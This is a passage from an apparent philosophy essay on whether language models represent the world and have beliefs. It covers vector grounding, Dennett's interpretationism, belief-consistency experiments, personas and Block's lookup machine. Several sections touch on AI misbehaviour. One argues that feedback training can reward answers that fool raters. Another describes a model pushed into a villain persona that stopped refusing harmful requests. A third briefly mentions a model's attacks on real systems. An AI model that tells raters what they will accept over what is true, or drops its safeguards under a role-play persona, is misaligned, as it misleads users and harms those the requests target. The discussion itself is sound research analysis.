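The most discussed application of teleosemantics to language models is by Coelho Mollo and Millière. They start from the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated in 1990 by imagining trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads to more Chinese words, never to the things they refer to. Language models work with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, but those numbers also come from text, so Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether any of them are about things in the world, such as dogs or uranium.

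*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that connecting words with pictures would not be enough for referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. Its example is a network that learns to predict recordings of everything that millions of people have ever seen, heard and done. The network would connect the word "dog" with the sight, sound and feel of dogs, but it would still have dealt only with recordings. The paper's final version (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. The system's internal states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given those states the function of carrying that information.

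On the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an indirect connection is enough. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because others have told them about it. A language model is also connected to the world through people, because the patterns in their writing about the world reflect what they found there.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, people compare a language model's answers to the same question, and a second network learns to predict which answers they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Because the people are told to prefer truthful answers, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that success depends on how the world is. A model with this history has the function of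 producing true statements, and it misrepresents the world when it produces a false one.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the blog post Kryszak commented on, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may start tracking the position on the board because this improves its predictions. They also argue that a camera or a robotic body is neither necessary nor sufficient, because what matters is whether training selected a state for the information it carries. Some recent robot models may qualify, because their training connects visual input with whether their actions succeed. Even then, the contents may not match human concepts. For example, "dog or dark horse" could be a single category for a network, although people have no word for it.

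### Text, approval or fact

The argument depends on what training selects for, and there are three obvious candidates. The first is predicting text, which a model learns to do before it receives any feedback. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still completed "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people write, which is all its training measured. This kind of training rewards a false completion if that is what people usually write.

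A model might still track the facts as a means of predicting text. Williams imagines a model continuing a passage by someone who is bad at geography. It might start from the real capital and then adjust its answer to make it suitably wrong. Experimenters could test whether a model tracks the facts by using cases where facts and word patterns differ. For example, "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", even though Canberra is the capital. They could alter the model's internal states to fit either the real capitals or the most common word pairs, and see which change improved its predictions more.

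Williams describes a study by Chen and colleagues (2023) that carried out part of this experiment. The researchers changed two models' internal activity while the models processed the names of cities. When they pushed the activity away from a city's true latitude and longitude, the models became much worse at naming its country. But the researchers did not make the matching change to word patterns, so their result does not show whether the models were relying on location or on word patterns. They also measured whether the answers were true, although both models had learned only to predict text.

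Williams agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that feedback makes a difference, because people reject false answers for being false. This is plausible when the raters know the facts. But suppose they judge answers to 100 questions and share misconceptions about ten of them. Training will then reward true answers to 90 questions and false answers to ten. "What raters accept" fits all 100 rewarded answers, ten more than "what is true" does.

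This does not refute the argument by itself, because on a historical theory the content of a response depends on why training kept it, and need not be its most common cause. The chatbot differs from the frog here, because a pellet never feeds a frog, however much it looks like a fly, but a false answer that convinces a rater earns the same reward as a true one. The rater's approval strengthens the response, and truth helps only by winning approval. This kind of training therefore seems better described as selecting for approval than for truth, at least on questions where raters are easy to fool.

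Some training checks the result more directly. In programming tasks, a computer runs the finished program, and some mathematical problems have known answers. An elegant but faulty program then fails, as the pellet does. These checks can miss errors, but the more they catch, the stronger the case that training selected for getting things right. What training selected for can vary by subject within a single model.

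### Replies to the argument

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, takes a similar objection much further. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that had to feed and flee, whereas training selects language models for producing adequate language. Cojocariu concludes that a model's connection with the world is only borrowed from the people who rate it. Part of the objection rests on Cojocariu's view that grounding is an organism's felt encounter with things, which a defender of teleosemantics need not accept. The more serious challenge is the contrast between feeding and producing acceptable language, which does not depend on that view. This challenge has less force against a model whose training includes running programs or moving a robot's arm.

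In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) replied that Coelho Mollo and Millière had missed the difference between direct and indirect grounding. People can learn about uranium from words only because they already have some words that they can connect with things by recognising and handling those things. Harnad estimates that about 1,000 such words would be enough to learn the rest of a dictionary from definitions, but a model that has only text has none. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it, because people supply whatever grounding there is.

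Coelho Mollo and Millière already accept that the connection runs through people, but they deny that this leaves the model's states without contents of their own. Harnad also wants words to mean something *to* the model. A state could have the function of tracking apples even if the model could not pick one out. But the two conditions leave out an advantage of recognising things. Someone who can pick up an apple and bite it can discover that it is made of wax.

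*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) questions whether the causal connections are definite enough. It observes that a language model has a single vector for the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share. This vector may have no main source, or its main source may be a famous boxer, even when the model is telling another Muhammad his credit score. This is a problem for the vector with which processing begins, but Goldstein and Levinstein explain that later layers change each vector in light of the surrounding text, so the model may be in different states for the boxer and the customer. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* adds that having a main cause would not make a vector a representation. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree, which is why they also require a history of selection.

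Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything or have minds, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. It has some value, because a state with a definite content can be false, and an engineer can then ask when and why it is false. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, goes further than Coelho Mollo and Millière and concludes that models have referential meaning with or without feedback. If feedback mainly selects for approval, it may matter less than Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose.

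### A standard that a response can fail to meet

Holt's criterion identifies what a response depends on. To allow for error, it also needs a standard that the response can fail to meet, and something other than the response's present causes must set that standard. Otherwise every cause of a mistaken response will count as part of what the response is about.

Perry's version comes close to supplying one, because it mentions the organism's interests, and a frog has an interest in food but none in pellets. Millikan's theory makes this more precise by explaining the frog's interests in terms of what helped its ancestors. The selective-response criterion could then be that a response is about a thing if it varies with that thing in suitable conditions, and if the thing's presence explains why earlier responses of the same kind succeeded and so persisted. The response would be mistaken when it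 occurs without that thing.

Self-correction can be evidence that a response was mistaken, but something else has to make it a mistake, so self-correction alone can't replace an appeal to history. If a frog snapped at a pellet, spat it out and then ignored pellets, we would have good evidence that it had been after food. But spitting out the pellet is another response, and it counts as correcting a mistake only if the snap was supposed to get food.

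Adding history means that a test can't be purely behavioural. A trained network and a swamp network would behave in the same way, but only the trained one could be wrong about anything. This is compatible with Perry's claim that minds are open to public inspection, since a history is as public as a movement, but an investigator has to look at the past as well as the present. A machine's past may be easier to investigate than a frog's, because nobody recorded which small dark things fed the frog's ancestors, whereas developers can keep the training data, the feedback and copies of the network from each stage of training.

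## Is a system a believer if treating it as one predicts what it does?

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *True Believers* (1981) that to have beliefs is simply to be a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and "voluminously" (that is, with a great many predictions) by supposing that it has them. If we can predict a trained network this way, we can also predict the matching swamp network, so both would be believers on Dennett's view.

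### Three ways of predicting

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works it out from what the thing is made of, what is acting on it and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. This is how people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. To predict what a clock pumped full of liquid helium will do, they have to go back to physics.

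To take the intentional stance towards a system is to treat it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. The predictor then predicts that it will act to get what it wants, based on what it believes.

Dennett gives rules for deciding which beliefs and desires to attribute to a system. The predictor first credits the system with every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. People in a crowded room could work out the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, but they don't, because they don't care. When the system is a person, the predictor first attributes desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. False beliefs need a special explanation, and even this relies mostly on true beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks there is a snake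 on a barstool is usually right that he is in a bar and that the stool is about a yard away. The predictor also begins by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the standard when the system falls short.

Treating a chess computer as a believer works well for predicting its moves. A player may have dozens of legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are any good, and someone who knows chess can identify these without knowing how the program works. The strategy even works a little for lightning. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Dennett thinks that real believers and things people merely find it handy to treat as believers differ in degree, though enormously, and he does not try to separate the two.

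### The lectern and the Martians

Dennett does not count a lectern as a believer, even though attributing beliefs and desires to it can predict what it does. If the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it should stay where it is, and it does. Dennett excludes it because the predictor already knew that it would not move and made up the beliefs to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance (treating a system as having beliefs and desires) gives predictions that are often impossible to get in any other practical way.

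But what is practical depends on who is predicting. An engineer can predict a thermostat's behaviour without the intentional stance, though other people may find the stance helpful. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians so intelligent that they could predict people's movements from physics alone. If a believer is something that an observer *needs* to treat as one, people would be believers to each other but not to the Martians.

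Dennett replies that Martians who predicted every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors would still be missing something. Countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and Martians who did not see this would not understand what they had predicted.

He also imagines a Martian and an Earthling competing to predict what will happen after they watch a woman answer the telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the path of every vehicle that might have hit the car on the way. To a Martian who knew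 nothing about beliefs and desires, the Earthling's success would look like magic. Dennett concludes that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective matter.

### Real patterns and useful fictions

Someone might accept all this and still think that attributing beliefs to a system is only a convenient way to predict its behaviour. Economists predict markets by assuming that buyers are perfectly informed, but nobody concludes from those predictions that buyers really are.

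In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) approaches this question through a general account of what makes a pattern real. A pattern is real, he says, if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example is a picture with ten rows of 90 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, except that a few dots are the wrong colour. Listing all 900 dots takes 900 bits, one yes-or-no answer for each dot. If only nine dots are wrong, stating the rule and listing the exceptions is much shorter. Each exception takes about ten bits to locate, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the nine take about 90. If the dots are random, no description is shorter than the full list.

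People's behaviour can have a pattern despite their lapses, just as the picture has one despite the wrong dots. To predict that someone will duck when a brick flies at them, we need only suppose that they see it and don't want to be hit. A physicist would have to trace the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles. The first method takes so much less work that it is worth accepting some errors.

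Astrologers also claim to find patterns in human affairs, but Dennett points out that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, though some have by selling them. He adds that beliefs affect what happens. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people take it to mean predicts the size of the crowd better than the sign's colour or lettering does.

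Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody could find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, yet engineers can be right or wrong about where it is. One critic objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions, and Dretske objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett thought his position was clearer than the labels "realism" and "instrumentalism", and left readers to choose which label to apply.

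These replies show that attributing beliefs is not arbitrary, but they don't establish that believing is just fitting the pattern. Fodor held that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain match them. If he is right, the pattern is evidence of beliefs, as the symptoms of polio are evidence of a virus. Dennett answers that the pattern in behaviour is beyond doubt, whereas the matching structures are a further hypothesis. In 1981 he thought some version of this hypothesis was probably correct, but he did not think beliefs would be unreal if it were false. By contrast, it would be strange to say that someone could have polio without the virus. Dennett's critics also point to machines that could produce the right pattern in the wrong way, such as the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a vast table.

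### The enriched thermostat

Dennett admits that it is too generous to say a thermostat believes the room is too cold, since it has no concept of heat or of rooms. With different attachments, the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. It would be more accurate to say it believes only that *something* is too low.

Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise people huddled together and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it that the room is cold. It learns some geography, so it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition gives its internal states more roles and makes the device harder to use for controlling a train. Eventually only one interpretation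 is practical, and it seems right to say that the device has beliefs about heat and this room. Dennett says there is no "magic moment" at which this happens.

The enriched device would also detect the change and adjust if someone moved it to a very different place. A chatbot without tools meets only half of this description. Its states have many uses, since it can infer that Winnipeg is cold in December and then compare fuels, but unlike a coding agent it can't check for changes in its surroundings.

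Even very complex internal organisation does not fully determine what a belief is about. Dennett says a simple thermostat's state is about a particular boiler because the thermostat is attached to that boiler. A person's belief that the boiler is on is likewise about the one in their own cellar, not its double on Twin Earth.

### Where Dennett and Holt agree

Holt would have accepted much of this. He and Dennett both think that outsiders can find out what a creature has in mind without finding a hidden subject behind its behaviour. Dennett also accepts that a system's connections with its surroundings help determine what its beliefs are about.

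However, Holt looks for the one object or situation on which a piece of behaviour depends, whereas Dennett looks for a set of beliefs and desires that makes sense of many actions together. Dennett's approach makes the woman who lies awake listening for a burglar much easier to understand. If she believes there is a burglar and does not want to be robbed, we can see why she would listen, lock her door and reach for the telephone. An observer who knew only that a branch was tapping on the window could not predict the telephone call.

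The same approach works for a soldier who knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was in command but didn't know that Truman's successor was. An interpreter can attribute only the first belief to him, which explains why he would obey Eisenhower's orders but would not bet that a future president was in command.

Dennett also avoids Chisholm's argument against defining beliefs one at a time, because he attributes beliefs and desires together. To do this, he has to assume that the system is roughly rational, which Holt did not have to assume about the hen. Chisholm wanted an explanation of belief that doesn't use the word, and Dennett doesn't provide one. An interpreter already has to know what it would be rational to do given certain beliefs and desires, and Dennett takes this knowledge for granted.

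### One number behind sixteen answers

If Dennett is right, experimenters can find out whether a language model has beliefs by checking how well they can predict its answers by attributing beliefs to it. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

Smolin and Wilder used three domains, with 500 cases in each, and gave the model 16 prompts about every case. In the first domain, the model read about a patient and had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and had to judge whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and had to judge which of two groups would have the higher average result.

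| Kind of prompt | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | What is the probability that this patient has kidney disease? |
| Choice from a five-point scale | 2 | Is it very unlikely, somewhat unlikely, and so on? |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20%. |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not. |
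| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy patient. |

The last three examples are the same problem in different words. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4*p* is at least 1 − *p*, or when *p* is at least 20%. A rational agent that cared only about the average result would therefore switch from no to yes at 20% in all three.

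Smolin and Wilder supposed that for each case the model has a single degree of belief, *z*, between 0 and 1. They did not simply take the model's stated probability as *z*, but treated it as a noisy measurement whose average is *z*. For the yes-or-no decisions, they used the formula

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ × logit(*z*)

where *a*ⱼ = 1 means that the model says yes to prompt *j*, and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The number *β*ⱼ, which must be positive, controls how sharply the answer depends on the belief, and *α*ⱼ helps to set the point at which yes becomes more likely than no. For example, if *β*ⱼ is 2 and *α*ⱼ is 2.77, the switch comes at a belief of 20%. A model with a belief of 10% would then say yes about 16% of the time, and one with a belief of 40% would say yes about 88% of the time.

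They estimated these numbers for each model and domain from some of the cases and tested them on the others. In the test cases, they worked out *z* from the three judgements of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and by *R*², roughly the share of the variation in the answers that the prediction accounts for.

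For the strongest models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 and *R*² was 60% to 90%. Both were much lower for the weaker models, which became more likely to say yes as *z* rose, but only weakly and noisily. The strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a definite threshold.

Smolin and Wilder also tried predicting answers in a domain, or to a kind of wording, that they had not used to estimate the numbers. Predictions for the strongest models remained good, with *R*² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, but those for the weaker models became considerably worse. The weaker models also often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. Their stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. Adding a second hidden number to the formula made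 almost no difference for any model.

These results are impressive, but a very simple program could do even better. It could calculate a patient's risk from age, weight and blood pressure, report the result, and say yes whenever the risk exceeds the threshold in the question. We could predict all its answers perfectly from that one number, although the program is hardly more of a believer than the thermostat. The evidence is stronger for language models because the same model answers this predictably about patients, werewolves and experiments, following instructions in ordinary English. On Dennett's view, this variety, as well as the accuracy, makes it worthwhile to attribute beliefs.

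Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions about questions with two possible answers, and they leave it to later work to test whether beliefs predict behaviour equally well in other tasks. They accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models have beliefs. They also warn that whatever plays the role of belief in a language model may work quite differently from belief in people.

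### Inconsistent probabilities

Other experiments make language models look less rational. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, studied how models change their probabilities when they get new evidence. Bayes' rule says what the new probability should be:

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*)

where *h* is a hypothesis and *e* is the evidence. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, and a test is positive for 80% of people who have it and 20% of people who do not. After a positive result, the probability should be 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%.

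Chen and colleagues tried several ways of getting models to take account of evidence. Some gave results close to Bayes' rule, while others seemed to rely on a rule of thumb the model had learned. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often did better on the task than the methods closer to Bayes' rule. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world badly, since even an exact calculation gives a bad answer if it starts from bad probabilities.

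This does not contradict Smolin and Wilder's results. They asked whether a model's answers about a fixed case agree with each other, while Chen and colleagues asked whether its probabilities change correctly. A model could use one number consistently in all its decisions and still revise that number badly. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues (2026) similarly observe that a decision-maker can truthfully hold beliefs that break the rules of probability, as people often do.

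Dennett's theory allows for some irrationality, because the predictor can lower the standard of rationality when necessary. But if a system were irrational in a new way each time, no set of beliefs would predict it. So for an interpretationist, the strongest evidence against a system having beliefs would be erratic answers, not biased ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models often broke the rules of probability when researchers collected their judgements from separate conversations, but that the stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation. This suggests that a conversation may be a better candidate for a believer than a model is.

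### Quasi-beliefs

Many philosophers reject interpretationism but want to discuss what a language model "thinks" without settling whether it really thinks. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers offers the word "quasi-belief" for this purpose. A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it is raining. This is what interpretationists say a belief is, but Chalmers uses it only to define quasi-belief.

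*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes a passage in which Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of a flat. Congdon thinks quasi-beliefs are so easy to have that they are not of much use, since even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing.

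This seems a fair complaint if the aim is to learn what is special about language models, but the word is still useful. Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence that strong models have quasi-beliefs. People who disagree about whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs can agree on this, then argue separately about what, if anything, quasi-beliefs lack. Dennett would say that a rich enough set of them lacks nothing.

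Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman start from the interpretationist view and apply it to chatbots. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, Goldstein and Lederman propose that a chatbot generally wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, because developers train it to be, and that it also has whatever goals the prompt gives it. This short list of desires predicts a great deal of what chatbots do.

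### Model, conversation or persona?

An interpretationist also has to say which system's behaviour the beliefs predict. Millions of people may be using the same model at once. It may generate a case for a defendant's guilt in one conversation and for the same defendant's innocence in another, so no single set of beliefs and desires will predict all its output. Goldstein and Lederman therefore attribute beliefs to each instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, and not to the model as a whole.

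Computers are not good candidates either. Beckmann and Butlin explain that successive replies in one conversation may come from servers in different states, and that each server may be handling many other conversations at once.

Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the text of the conversation from the last. A thread can survive a change of model, for example when a company's software passes a hard question to a slower model. But Beckmann and Butlin think such a change would give us two minds in succession, because the new model gets the text but not the internal states of the old one. If the old model had written half a line of verse and was heading for a particular rhyme, the new one may well choose another. The philosopher Jonathan Birch goes further and argues that too little connects the successive steps of a conversation for there to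 be any lasting individual. Against him, Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend the view that the characters people talk to have minds, which exist as real patterns in Dennett's sense.

Smolin and Wilder tested how much models' answers depend on the conversation. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. But answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers that followed another. So it seems sensible to attribute some beliefs to the model, such as general knowledge about kidney disease, and others to the conversation, such as a suspicion that a certain player is a werewolf.

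A model's apparent beliefs may depend on the character it is playing, which could be a doctor, a villain or a ghost. *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) considers the idea that such systems "merely" role-play. An actor playing Macbeth says that he sees a dagger, but the audience does not conclude that the actor believes it. Congdon similarly objects that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions of what a character would say than beliefs.

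Beckmann and Butlin reply that some characters are much more than passing roles. They call a stable set of dispositions that recurs across contexts a "persona", such as the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. One sign that a character is more than a role is that it changes the rest of the model's behaviour. They describe research in which an assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refused harmful requests, whereas a model that researchers had pushed much further into the part did not. We can best predict the first model's behaviour by treating it as an assistant that is acting, and the second's by treating it as Voldemort.

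They also studied how a persona lasts through a conversation, using one in which the model Qwen 3 32B had gradually come to present itself as a conscious being. When they asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted its stored traces of its own earlier replies towards the assistant persona without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. Two conversations with identical text can therefore need different interpretations, which is a problem for anyone who identifies the believer with the text.

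Beckmann and Butlin end up with three serious candidates for the believer: the instance, the part of an instance in which one persona is active, or whatever produces that persona in every conversation with the model. If a persona is a mind, a conversation that drifts from one persona to another contains two minds. The main objection is that the later persona can still draw on what happened under the earlier one. The railway worker Phineas Gage had a very different personality after an iron rod went through his head, but he kept his memories, and most people would say he was the same man.

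An interpretationist may not have to choose between the model and the persona as the believer. Someone predicting whether a chatbot knows the capital of France can treat the model as the believer, while someone predicting whether it will refuse a request needs to know which persona is active. If both predictions succeed, Dennett's theory allows both patterns to be real, though it is less helpful for counting the minds in a data centre.

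### Two interpretations that predict equally well

Even when it is clear which system to interpret, two different sets of beliefs and desires may fit it equally well. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, for example, we can raise logit(*z*) by the same amount, *c*, in every case and lower each *α*ⱼ by *β*ⱼ × *c*. The changes cancel out, so the formula predicts the same decisions. Those decisions could therefore be explained by a belief that disease is likely combined with reluctance to screen, or by a belief that disease is less likely combined with a stronger desire to screen.

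Smolin and Wilder choose between these interpretations by using the model's stated probability to set the scale of *z*. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the model accurately reports what it believes. One could instead assume that the model follows the prompt's instruction to screen at 20%, but that is an assumption about what it wants.

Dennett has two replies. The first, which he takes from the computer scientist John McCarthy, compares interpretation to breaking a code. A short coded message may have several possible solutions, but the longer the message, the less likely that two unrelated solutions will both make sense. People do and say so much that Dennett thinks the problem hardly ever arises in practice. The same may be true of a language model if an observer considers thousands of its answers on many subjects rather than just 16 about kidneys.

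Dennett's other reply is to accept that two interpretations could disagree without either being better overall. In *Real Patterns*, he imagines that Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella in different ways. Their predictions usually agree, and each puts his own failures down to noise. When they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, with no pattern that either could use to improve. Brown might predict that Ella will kill herself, and Jones that she will not. Dennett says that even if she does, Brown's interpretation need not be the better one overall, and there may be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs she really had.

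This is hard to accept about something as serious as suicide. Dennett concedes that in the last moments before Ella acted, the evidence would probably favour Brown. He also accepts that a closer look might have revealed earlier what she was going to do, but says that this would mean giving up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. A critic can reply that if looking inside Ella would have shown what she was going to do, it might also have shown what she intended. Dennett could answer that a brain state that predicts an action is not automatically an intention, and that only its place in the wider pattern could make it one.

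Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real systems also allowed two interpretations, but Anthropic could rerun the model with different evidence, which nobody can do with Ella. Two interpretations that fit everything a model has done may still lead to different predictions about a new trial. Dennett's claim that no deeper fact could decide between them applies only if they still do equally well after all such trials.

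## Does it matter how the behaviour is produced?

If two machines would give the same replies to every possible message, Dennett's intentional stance is equally useful for predicting both. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that one of them could be intelligent and the other not. He used "psychologism" for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being good at solving problems.

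### A machine that looks up its replies

Block began by giving behaviourists the best definition of intelligence he could. Turing's test relies on a human judge, and judges are easy to fool. The chatbot ELIZA picked out key words and answered with stock phrases, yet its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. So Block dropped the judge and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He granted for the sake of argument that someone could define "sensibly" without mentioning minds.

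This definition avoids the usual objections to behaviourism. People who are paralysed, or who choose to act stupid, still have the capacity to reply sensibly. Although someone can pretend to be in pain, it is hard to see how anything could perfectly pretend to be intelligent without being intelligent.

Block describes a machine that converses by looking up recorded replies. People could type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, because English has finitely many words. Block imagines a huge team of programmers picking out every string that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, and recording these strings on tape. The programmers might choose the replies by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, A, the machine finds the strings that start with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If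 the person then types C, the machine finds the strings that start with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

This machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so it meets the definition. But Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it and put it at that point in the conversation. He concludes that the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

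Block does not think this makes every machine's intelligence really its programmers'. If engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, the solutions would be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents did a lot to produce it. He also says that the lookup machine would be no more intelligent if its tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. He therefore objects to the simplicity of the machine's processing, not to its history, which was the basis of the complaint about Swampman.

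A behaviourist could accuse Block of giving "intelligent" a new meaning. Block answers with the example of a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once, as Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. Anyone who finds this out will stop thinking that the player is brilliant, without having changed what they mean by the word. This seems right. People usually judge intelligence by performance, but they already accept that some ways of producing a performance make it misleading.

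*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, counts against its being intelligent.

The machine can't discuss this morning's news unless someone updates the tapes, but Block points out that Robinson Crusoe couldn't have done so either. He also extends the example from conversation to behaviour in general. If a robot's eyes send it pictures made of black and white dots, it can receive only finitely many series of pictures in a lifetime, and programmers could in principle store a movement for each one. Such a robot would look again at a hawk, reach for a glass and correct its mistakes. It would pass any test of behaviour, including Holt's, so anyone who denies that it has a mind has to appeal to what is inside it.

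In 1983, the philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a similar case, in which a computer on Mars controls a human body by radio. The computer receives signals from the body's senses and holds a vast but finite list of what a typical person would do after any given history of stimulation. It looks up the right movement and sends the instruction back. If we ignore the radio delay, the body behaves just like a person, but Peacocke thought it had no beliefs.

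Peacocke's puppet is mindless because there is only a list at the other end, not because its controls are far away. If someone's brain were on Mars and controlled their body by radio, they would still think. If a Martian worked the controls, the mind involved would be the Martian's, just as the intelligence that comes out of a two-way radio belongs to the person at the other end. Similarly, whether a chatbot thinks does not depend on how far away its computer is.

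### How big the table would be

Block roughly estimated that his table would contain 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He assumed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ strings. He argued that this size doesn't matter because the machine only has to be logically possible. A definition of what intelligence is must hold in every possible case, so a single possible counterexample refutes it.

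We can do the same calculation for a language model. Models work with pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary might contain 50,000 of them. The number of strings that are 1,000 pieces long, or roughly 750 English words, is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10^(1,000 × log₁₀ 50,000) ≈ 10^(1,000 × 4.699) = 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

Most of these strings are gibberish, but no physical system could store the table even without them. Suppose that only ten pieces make sense at each point, that the user types half of the text, and that the machine stores just one reply to each message. The table would still need about 10⁵⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

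By comparison, a model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. It has to compress, so the same parameters must help to produce many different replies. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) say that models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and that they produce text that does not appear in their training data.

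However, a program can compress its responses without understanding them. ELIZA could reply to any message with about 200 lines of code, because a rule that turns "I am sad" into "Why are you sad?" also works for endlessly many other sentences. The size of the table rules out only one explanation of what language models do. They might still rely on an enormous collection of shallow rules. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptical view of this kind, on which models do well when a task resembles their training examples and badly when it doesn't.

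Dennett responded to Block by amending the definition of intelligence. He proposed that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly without its search growing exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block pointed out that this condition concerns what happens inside the system, so Dennett had accepted psychologism. Block also saw a problem with both readings of the condition. If a system only has to postpone the exponential growth for long enough, some version of the lookup machine might qualify, but if it has to avoid that growth altogether, people might not qualify.

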